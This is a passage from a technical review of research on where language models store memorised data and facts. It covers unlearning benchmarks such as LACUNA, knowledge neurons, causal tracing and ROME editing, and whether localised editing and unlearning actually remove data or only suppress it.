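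The planted sentences may have been unusually easy to find, because the model learned each one by itself and all of the change went into a few neurons. Recall also depended on how many neurons the sentence was trained into. For Hard Concrete in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, recall was 34.3% when the sentence was in 1% of the neurons and the method picked 1%. It rose to 48.5% when the sentence was in 0.1% and the method picked 0.1%, even though a random pick was ten times less likely to find the right neurons. One explanation the researchers give is that some of the trained neurons may not have contributed to the memory, which is less likely when fewer are trained. The experiments covered only MLP layers, so they don't show whether the methods can find data in attention layers.

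### Personal data in a random 5% of the weights

Chang and colleagues tested methods for finding memories. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the data to be removed. They use the term "localisation precision" for how well the changed weights match the weights that hold the data.

They took two partly trained OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about 1,200 invented people, and questions and answers about each person's details. The texts about these people imitated formats such as encyclopaedia articles, social media posts and forum discussions.

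The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights that didn't overlap with any other group's. The input embeddings, normalisation layers and last two transformer blocks were not eligible. The researchers used gradient masking so that texts about a group's members could update only the weights in that group's mask, while ordinary text could update every weight. Three groups supplied the forget set (the data to remove) and the other three supplied the retain set (the data to keep), so each set was stored in a separate 15% of the eligible weights.

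They then trained the last two blocks to answer questions about personal details, using 150 of the people. From the others, they kept those whose details the model had memorised. For each of four details (e-mail address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number), they selected 200 people, half for the forget set and half for the retain set. In every unlearning experiment, the model had to forget one kind of detail and keep another, because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind. A real request to delete one person's e-mail address and keep everyone else's would therefore be harder than these experiments.

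Boglioni and colleagues found that the models' general ability hardly changed on most of the benchmarks they tried. They also trained a classifier to tell from the weights alone which ones had been in a mask. It scored 0.485, while guessing would score 0.438, so planting the data had left almost no detectable trace in the weights.

### Reading the score

To measure localisation precision, the researchers give every weight a score for how much the unlearning method changed it. They then calculate a standard statistic called ROC AUC:

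AUC = the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a random weight outside it

Ties count as half. Suppose a method changes two weights inside the mask by 0.5 and 0.2, and three weights outside it by 0.3, 0.1 and 0. There are six ways to pair an inside weight with an outside one. The change of 0.5 is larger than all three outside changes, and the change of 0.2 is larger than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changed weights without regard to the mask would score about 0.5, and one that changed every weight inside the mask more than any weight outside it would score 1.

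Besides the size of each weight's change, Boglioni and colleagues checked whether unlearning reversed the change that planting the data had made, and whether the weight changed more than it did when the same method ran on a control model without the masking. They also combined all the scores in a classifier. They reported the highest AUC that any of these gave, so the published figures favour the methods.

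### Good forgetting in the wrong weights

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model against the answers it should forget, weakening the updates as the model becomes less confident in those answers. AlphaEdit changes the output weights of a few MLP layers, which earlier researchers had chosen with the help of causal tracing. It limits its changes to directions that should leave other facts intact. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget set and the retain set differ, and changes only those parts.

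For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues built OracleGrad, a method that is given the forget mask. It trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, changing only the weights in the mask. The table gives the results for e-mail addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The second-to-last column shows the change in the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

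| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens still correct | Change on MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 means that if we paired a random weight that held the forget data with a random weight that didn't 1,000 times, the one that held the data would have the higher score about 515 times. The other two methods were exactly at chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leave much of the model untouched, and the unchanged weights all get the same score, which could hide some precision in the parts they do change. But the results were no better when only those parts were examined.

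The results were almost the same for the other three details and for the larger model. The three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516 throughout, and OracleGrad between 0.910 and 0.915. OracleGrad's high score is unsurprising, since the researchers had given it information about where to look. The score is probably below 1 because some weights in the mask did not change and so tied with the weights outside it.

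A method can evidently stop a model from giving an answer without targeting the weights that hold it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, MemFlex reduced the share of correct tokens to zero for both birth cities and driver's licences, even though its AUC for locating the weights that held them was no higher than 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. Judging by the model's answers alone, the data would have seemed to be gone.

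Knowing the mask seems to have helped OracleGrad avoid damaging the rest of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by 1.5 points at most. However, the two methods also train the model differently, so the mask may not account for the whole gap. Testing this would require running OracleGrad with a mask that covers the same number of weights, chosen at random. If that version did much worse, the location of the changes would have to be the reason.

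### Does the data come back?

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They trained each model again to answer questions about the personal details of people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted each model 200 times for each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted a person's data as leaked if the correct detail appeared at least once.

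Models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the e-mail addresses in the forget set. Those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The researchers take this as a sign that precise changes erase data, while imprecise ones only hide it.

But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for the two numerical details, phone numbers and driver's licences. Its AUC for these was about 0.515, close to its score for e-mail addresses. A method therefore did not need high localisation precision to withstand this attack.

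The methods had removed different amounts of data before the attack, which may explain part of the pattern. In the smaller model, SimNPO left 17.7% of the e-mail tokens correct and OracleGrad only 1.6%, so more remained to be recovered after SimNPO. For phone numbers, SimNPO left 1.7% and OracleGrad 6.3%, and for licences both left less than 1%. This can't be the full explanation, because in the larger model MemFlex and OracleGrad both left 1.6% of the e-mail tokens correct, yet MemFlex was unusually robust only for phone numbers, where it leaked nobody's number.

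In several cases, the model leaked details about almost exactly the same people after SimNPO as after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details are simply hard to unlearn, but caution that the comparison rests on few leaks. Some of the leaked e-mail addresses could be lucky guesses, because an address often contains its owner's name and the model had 200 attempts. Running the attack on a model that was not trained on these people's details would show how often such guesses succeed. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one with every method, but the researchers do not know whether it had forgotten more or the attack was too weak for it.

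### Would ordinary training put data in such places?

LACUNA stores personal data, such as e-mail addresses, in a random 5% of the weights, scattered over nearly the whole model. Ordinary training seems unlikely to store data this way. If it never does, a method could fail on LACUNA and still find naturally memorised data.

This objection is stronger because a weight's gradient depends on the activation entering it and the gradient at the output it feeds, not on whether the weight belongs to a randomly chosen mask. An unlearning method that follows the gradient will therefore change weights inside and outside the mask by similar amounts, and should score close to 0.5 almost regardless of how well it unlearns. In ordinary training, the gradients that store the data have the same form as those that later remove it, and nothing discards 95% of each update, so the two sets of changes might overlap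 much more.

The masks also seem to have hindered memorisation. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the personal data to be useful, and even with 5% they memorised less than they did without masks. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason. One per cent of a billion-parameter model is about 10 million weights, which could hold 20 million bits at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Each group had about 200 people with up to 27 details each, which would take up about 540,000 bits at most, even at a generous 100 bits per detail.

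In early experiments, Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised about as much as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's design. But the shape of the mask could still matter a great deal for finding the data. Chang and colleagues planted their sentences in whole neurons, and all five of their methods found those neurons far more often than chance. The two results are hard to compare because Chang and colleagues tested methods built to find memories, while LACUNA tested methods built to remove them. LACUNA's comparison does not include Hard Concrete or any other method that searches for individual neurons.

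The low scores therefore show that these unlearning methods miss data in scattered weights, but not whether they would also miss data that the model had stored in its own way. Boglioni and colleagues concede that localising knowledge may not always be realistic, and that memories may not be very localised in dense models, where every weight helps to process every token. For sensitive data, they suggest that confining memorisation to particular weights or modules during training may be better than letting it spread and searching for it later.

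A fairer test would plant the data where ordinary training tends to put it. Researchers could train a model normally on the personal data and record which weights, neurons or directions changed most. They could then train a fresh copy of the original model on the same data, changing only those parts. This would avoid the circularity, because the second round of training would put the data in those parts whether or not the first model had relied on them. Running each method on data planted in scattered weights, in whole neurons and in directions would also show whether it fails in general or only with some kinds of storage.

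The amount of exposure should also be more realistic. Texts and questions about the invented people made up about 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion tokens in LACUNA's training mixture, or 44%. In ordinary training, a private person's phone number might appear a few times among trillions of tokens, and a model could store such rare data differently.

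## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to edit it?

Researchers often check a suspected storage location by editing that part of the model and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Most of this work concerns facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and only some of it applies to memorised documents.

A fact recurs in many documents and in many wordings. If developers left out one of those documents, the model would still learn the fact from the others, so its ability to state the fact does not show that it has memorised any particular document. A memorised passage has a fixed wording and may occur only a few times. A good edit to a fact changes the model's answer, often a single word, however someone phrases the question, whereas changing one token is enough to stop exact recall of a passage. Experiments on facts can show whether a way of reasoning about locations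 is sound, but the layers that matter for facts may differ from those that matter for memorised passages.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Most searches for facts look in the MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described such a layer as a memory with one entry per neuron. Leaving out constants, its output is

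output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input for one token, and f is a simple function such as ReLU. The key kᵢ is the list of weights into neuron i, so x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The value vᵢ is the list of weights out of the neuron. The layer adds vᵢ to its output in proportion to the match.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and human annotators found at least one shared pattern for every key. The texts often ended with the same word for keys in the lower layers, while those for keys in the upper layers were more likely to share a topic, such as television programmes. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word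 matched the actual next word in the text that most activated the key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes feed-forward layers as key-value memories, as one interpretation of what they do. But this interpretation does not imply that each fact has its own entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

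### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the entries behind individual facts. They used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each MLP neuron by applying integrated gradients to its activation a alone:

score = ā × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αā)/∂a dα

P is the probability of the correct answer, and ā is the neuron's actual activation. Because the method changes only one neuron at a time, the score equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. The method can therefore miss duplicated information, as zero-out can.

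Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and then they kept only the neurons selected for most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is low partly because they adjusted the last step until the average for each type of fact was between two and five.

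Switching these neurons off reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared 0.09. The neurons clearly contribute to the answer and are fairly specific to it. However, most of the probability remained when they were off, so other parts of the model must also support the fact.

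### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a different way to find facts, called causal tracing. It runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
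3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

The effect of those activations is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

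Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, like the matrix in the outer-product example. Each key is a pattern across all the layer's neurons, so a fact does not need its own neuron.

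To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\*, the average input to the matrix at the last token of "Space Needle" across a set of random opening phrases. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix W to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

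The new matrix gives exactly v\* for k\*. C measures how strongly ordinary inputs point in each direction, estimated from Wikipedia text. Dividing by C makes the edit smaller in the directions that other inputs use heavily. Suppose inputs have two dimensions, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the output for another key, (1, 0), shifts by 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change made for k\*. Without C it would shift by 50%.

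The table shows results for 7,500 false facts that Meng and colleagues inserted into GPT2-XL one at a time. The last column covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other buildings in Seattle.

| Method | New answer more likely than the old one | The same with rephrased prompts | Old answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
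| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked, but Dai and colleagues had developed that method for a different kind of model. ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to rephrased prompts without much harm to facts about similar subjects. It worked best when applied at the last token of the subject's name, and its edits generalised best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effect was largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

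Even a successful edit changes only part of what a person would call the fact. ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing how a model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark, and a second edit is needed to change that answer.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Tracing and editing results matched when averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they also matched for individual facts. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak effect at that layer.

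They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. For the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn and measured success by

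rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Nearly every edit worked, so a weak correlation between tracing results and edit success was hard to avoid. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they measured success on rephrased prompts and similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit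 success, which left room for tracing to explain more, but it explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing.

The part most involved in recalling a fact is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it. In Meng and colleagues' results, activations in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, had a strong tracing effect because the model was about to give its answer. Yet when the researchers edited the late attention layers, the model repeated the new answer without applying it more generally.

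Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still changed the model's answers about them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is. Layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to its score for "Seattle", and an edit to layer 6 adds 8 to its score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 6 held nothing about the Space Needle before the edit and the later layers still hold the old information. Real layers also affect one another, but this simplified example shows why changing an answer need not remove the original fact.

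Some researchers now skip tracing altogether. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing moral judgements in language models, applied ROME to a default layer.

### Does a successful edit show where something was stored?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that if editing one part of a model changes a behaviour, the behaviour must be located there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful.

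Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random heads. The chosen heads did far better, which seemed to confirm the location. But the method calculated the vectors from the same activations it had used to choose the heads, so it may have produced poor vectors for the others. They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads:

r′ = r + (a · o)Wb

Here r is the state the layer would normally pass on, o is the combined output of its heads, and W is the matrix that adds this output to the model's running state. Training determines b, the vector to add, and a, which controls how strongly to add it for a given input. The researchers restrict the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

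Trained edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as a trained edit to every head, but random sets of 16 were often just as good. Five of 24 random heads, each edited alone, also matched the full edit, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. Since several heads worked equally well, success at any one of them could not show that truthfulness was located there.

Even when an edit added its vector through a single head, it could draw on the output of every head in the layer, so it was not fully confined to that head. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, which may behave differently from a stored fact or passage. The experiment still shows why an editing test needs to include random locations for comparison, with edits designed for those locations.

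A trained edit can add something the model did not have, so it mainly tests whether part of the model can control the behaviour. Zeroing neurons, as Chang and colleagues did, gives better evidence of where a model depends on stored data. ROME's success is weaker evidence because any matrix can take a new key and value, whether or not the model already used it as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same update to several matrices in Mamba, a model with a different design.

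### In defence of locating facts

Causal tracing has been useful in ways that the correlation does not capture. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and still regard tracing as informative about where a model's activations carry a fact. In their view, where a fact is carried and where best to edit it are different questions, so a poor match between tracing results and editing success does not prove that tracing is wrong.

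Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, an edit should work in any of those layers, wherever the original fact is stored, which fits the weak correlation. But if any middle layer can store a new fact, a successful edit in one of them does not show that the old fact was there. The conjecture also does not explain why ROME could change answers from layers outside the middle of the model.

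Another possibility is that tracing finds only part of what an edit needs. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that locating methods tend to find areas related to the entity (the Space Needle, for example) and not the whole fact. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject's name, so it may mostly show where the model identifies the subject. Adding noise to the words for the relation, such as "is in downtown", would help test this.

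### Locations that go out of date

Even an accurate location may stop being accurate once the model trains further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning the set of weight matrices and connections that the model most depends on for that task. They measured how far it moved by

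circuit distance = Σ |effect of a connection before training − its effect after training|

with the total scaled so that they could compare tasks. In Mistral-7B, the attention parts of the circuits moved more than the MLP parts. For two factual tasks, the distances were 1.15 and 1.20 for attention and 0.46 and 0.41 for MLP layers. For two tasks that depend on manipulating sequences, they were 1.65 and 1.54 for attention and 0.84 and 0.74 for MLP layers. Circuits moved even when the model had answered every training example correctly from the start.

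The researchers then tested whether training only the components in the original circuit helped. For arithmetic, this was no better than training the same number of random components. The next table shows the results of training Mistral-7B to lose an ability while keeping its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Induction here means completing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

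| Ability to remove | Components trained | Accuracy on that ability | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Locating the components helped slightly with biology, beating a random choice of components by 2.0 points on removal and 1.6 on OpenBookQA. For induction, the differences were less than one point. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation seems to work in editing and unlearning because those tasks mostly involve factual knowledge, whose circuits move least. They call this an "illusion of effectiveness", but the benefit for factual tasks seems real, though small.

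They also fine-tuned a model on arithmetic, found the circuit it used afterwards, then restarted training and used that circuit to choose which components to train. This worked better than using the circuit found before fine-tuning, both for arithmetic and for the ability they wanted to keep. Location can therefore matter if it is where the model will perform the task after training. A developer would normally have to train the model once to find that location, although gradients may give an early indication.

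Outdated locations are probably a smaller problem for a single ROME edit, which uses the model's current weights, than for a long series of training steps. Chen and colleagues believe their conclusions extend to editing, but their main experiments use fine-tuning. They also treat whole weight matrices as components, so a fact could move between neurons in the same matrix without changing the circuit distance. If a memorised passage depends on a few neurons, even a small move like this could make an earlier search useless.

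## Does targeting particular weights make unlearning work and last?

Unlearning has to meet a higher standard than editing. The unlearned model should match the answers and general abilities of a model retrained without the forget set, and it should not recover the forget set under further training. Even the retrained model could learn something about the forget set from related data, so a fair test is whether the unlearned model relearns it faster than the retrained model.

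Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal definition. It compares probabilities, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights. For every set R of possible models,

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other. Estimating these probabilities takes a great many training runs, so most experiments compare a few outputs instead, such as accuracy on the forget set.

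Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that "unlearning" refers to two different goals. They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject. Suppose a developer removes 10 of the 1,000 articles about a virus from a model. A model retrained without those 10 would still know about the virus from the other 990, so its answers should hardly change. To unlearn the whole subject, the model would have to behave as if it had seen none of the 1,000, even if the developer can identify only 10. Studies of localised unlearning have pursued both goals, which makes their results harder to compare.

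### Resetting the weights that matter most

In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) describe a localised method for image classifiers called Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). It has four steps:

1. Score each weight θ by |θ × g|, where g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set.
2. Score each neuron (or channel) by averaging the highest scores among its weights.
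3. Select the highest-scoring neurons until they contain a chosen share of the network's weights, such as 30%.
4. Reset the selected weights to random starting values, then train them on the retain set while most of the network stays fixed.

The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.05, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2. Ranking by gradient alone would put the smaller weight first, although setting it to zero would change the network less.

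Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared several scoring rules on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set was half the images from two of the ten classes, or 10% of the training data. They used each rule to select 15% of the weights, which they then reset and retrained. The table shows each network's accuracy minus that of a network retrained without the forget set, in percentage points, so zero is ideal.

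| Score | What it selects | Forget set | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the forget set | Single weights | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| | Channels | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Size of the weight | Single weights | −15.5 | −10.8 |
| | Channels | −6.0 | −5.6 |
| Weight × gradient on all training data | Single weights | −14.0 | −10.6 |
| | Channels | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight × gradient on the forget set (DEL) | Single weights | −15.1 | −11.6 |
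| | Channels | −1.6 | −4.4 |

DEL's rule, applied to channels, came closest to the retrained network on the forget set. The same rule did almost as well when it used all the training data instead of singling out the forget set. When the forget set was a random sample from all ten classes, DEL's rule scored 0.7 points below the retrained network, the version using all the training data scored 1.7 points below, and choosing channels by the size of their weights scored 1.3 points below. Much of DEL's success may therefore come from resetting channels that the network relies on for all its images.

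The choice of channels still mattered. As a control, the researchers reset the same number of randomly chosen channels in each layer. With 16% of the weights reset, this left accuracy on the forget set 8.6 points too high, compared with 2.9 for DEL. They conclude that localised unlearning works "beyond doubt" because it finds critical weights. However, the random resets also lowered accuracy on new images by less, 1.9 points compared with 2.6 for DEL. They may have disturbed the network less, and resetting more channels at random might have produced as much forgetting with a similar loss of accuracy.

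Locations suggested by research on memorisation did not work well without changes. Resetting only the last layers removed too little, while resetting the first layers removed more but lowered accuracy on new images. The search by Maini and colleagues takes one image at a time and picks out channels until the prediction flips. Resetting those channels and then retraining on the retain set still left accuracy on the forget set 13.3 points too high. Flipping a prediction evidently does not remove everything the network learned from the image.

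With 30% of the weights reset, DEL's accuracy was within 0.4 points of the retrained network's on the forget set and 2.2 points below it on new images. SalUn, an earlier localised method that selects individual weights by their gradients and trains them on random labels, was 2.8 points above the retrained network on the forget set and 4.6 points below it on new images. DEL did less well on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where it was within 0.8 points of the retrained network on the forget set but 5.2 points below it on new images. Training the whole network further on the retain set left it only 0.5 points below the retrained network on new images, but 7.0 points above it on the forget set.

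Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which use a network's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. DEL usually came closest to the retrained network. But for a vision transformer trained on house numbers, with a random forget set, some methods that changed every weight did better than all the localised ones. Since these tests use only the network's outputs, they don't show whether further training would bring the forgotten images back.

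### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no such advantage in language models. They tried to remove 10% of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Three localisation methods each selected 10% of the value vectors, the lists of weights leading out of MLP neurons. The researchers updated only those vectors with NPO, an unlearning method that treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples.

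Stopping each method at one arbitrary point could favour the methods that forget more or those that preserve more. Lee and colleagues therefore tracked both throughout unlearning. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs to see less of a text before it can complete the rest. They then plotted

forgetting = 1 − extraction strength on the forget set

against extraction strength on the retain set, and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

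| How the researchers chose the vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The random choice did best in both models. This could mean that location is unimportant, or that the three methods picked the wrong vectors. To find out which, Lee and colleagues controlled where the model stored the forget set:

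1. They trained a model on the retain set, changing all its weights. This is the model that unlearning should recover.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They ran each unlearning method twice, once on the vectors that held the forget set and once on a different random 10%.

Targeting the right location made almost no difference. With NPO in the Llama model, the average area was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Each comparison used only five runs, so a small benefit could have been missed, but the average gap in area between paired runs was never more than 0.018.

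One possible explanation is that these unlearning methods use only the model's final outputs or a few of its internal states, so they have little information about how each vector should change. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the output of every MLP layer in the model trained without the forget set. The wrong vectors again did about as well as the right ones.

In the wrong-location runs, however, the vectors that held the forget set never changed. The model must have learned to counteract them, much as an edit in one layer can override a fact held in others. Anything that weakens this counteraction could bring the answer back. The equal scores show that changing the weights in either location can suppress the data equally well, but they don't show that the data is gone in both cases.

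For this reason, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for testing a model's weights as well as its behaviour. They identified vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

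Lee and colleagues acknowledge that training the forget set into a fixed group of vectors is artificial. They chose 10% of the vectors because the model then learned the data about as well as when all its weights could change. Their experiment also leaves out attention layers.

### Where a model looks up a fact and where it gives the answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that location can matter a great deal, depending on which part of the recall process researchers target. When a model reads an athlete's name, some of its MLP layers add information about the athlete, such as their sport, to the model's activations. Guo and colleagues call this fact lookup. Other parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

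Causal tracing and similar methods search for the parts of a model that most affect its final answer, so they may pick out the parts that extract a fact rather than those that look it up. An edit to the extraction stage might stop a model from completing "Fact: this athlete plays the sport of" with "basketball". But "basketball" would still be in its activations, and another type of question could elicit it through other parts of the model.

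To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. More varied facts have too many possible answers for probing, so for those the researchers first found the components that directly affected the answer. They then chose the MLP layers that most affected the answer through those components.

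The researchers tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained each model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while preserving its other answers. They kept the number of trainable weights the same for lookup, causal tracing and random locations.

The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models edited this way gave the new answer more often than models edited anywhere else, by a margin of over 40%. The other locations included random MLP layers, so the benefit did not come just from editing only MLP layers. Lookup edits to the more varied facts also held up best when the researchers rephrased the questions.

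To test relearning, the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is worse than random guessing among three sports, which would be right a third of the time. The models would then have kept the false answers, whereas a model retrained without the athletes' data would not be expected to favour them. The edit may have replaced the old fact without returning the model to the state it would have been in had it never learned that fact.

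Tests with probes gave similar results. After causal tracing edits, probes could still recover almost every athlete's original sport from the activations in early layers. They recovered it least often after lookup edits. This test somewhat favours the lookup method, because the researchers had used similar probes to choose its layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

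Only the edits to individual athletes provide evidence that targeting lookup makes forgetting last longer. When the researchers edited every athlete in a sport, the models easily relearned the sport from half of the athletes, wherever the edit was made. For the more varied facts, the models relearned almost nothing, again regardless of the edit's location.

### Damage to similar examples

Even if an unlearning method removes the right data, it may harm similar data that should stay. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, show how this happens with gradient ascent in linear regression. Let x_f be the features of the deleted example and x_q those of an example to keep. Each step of gradient ascent moves the weights along x_f, and the prediction for x_q changes by

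2η × (x_q · x_f) × (error on the deleted example)

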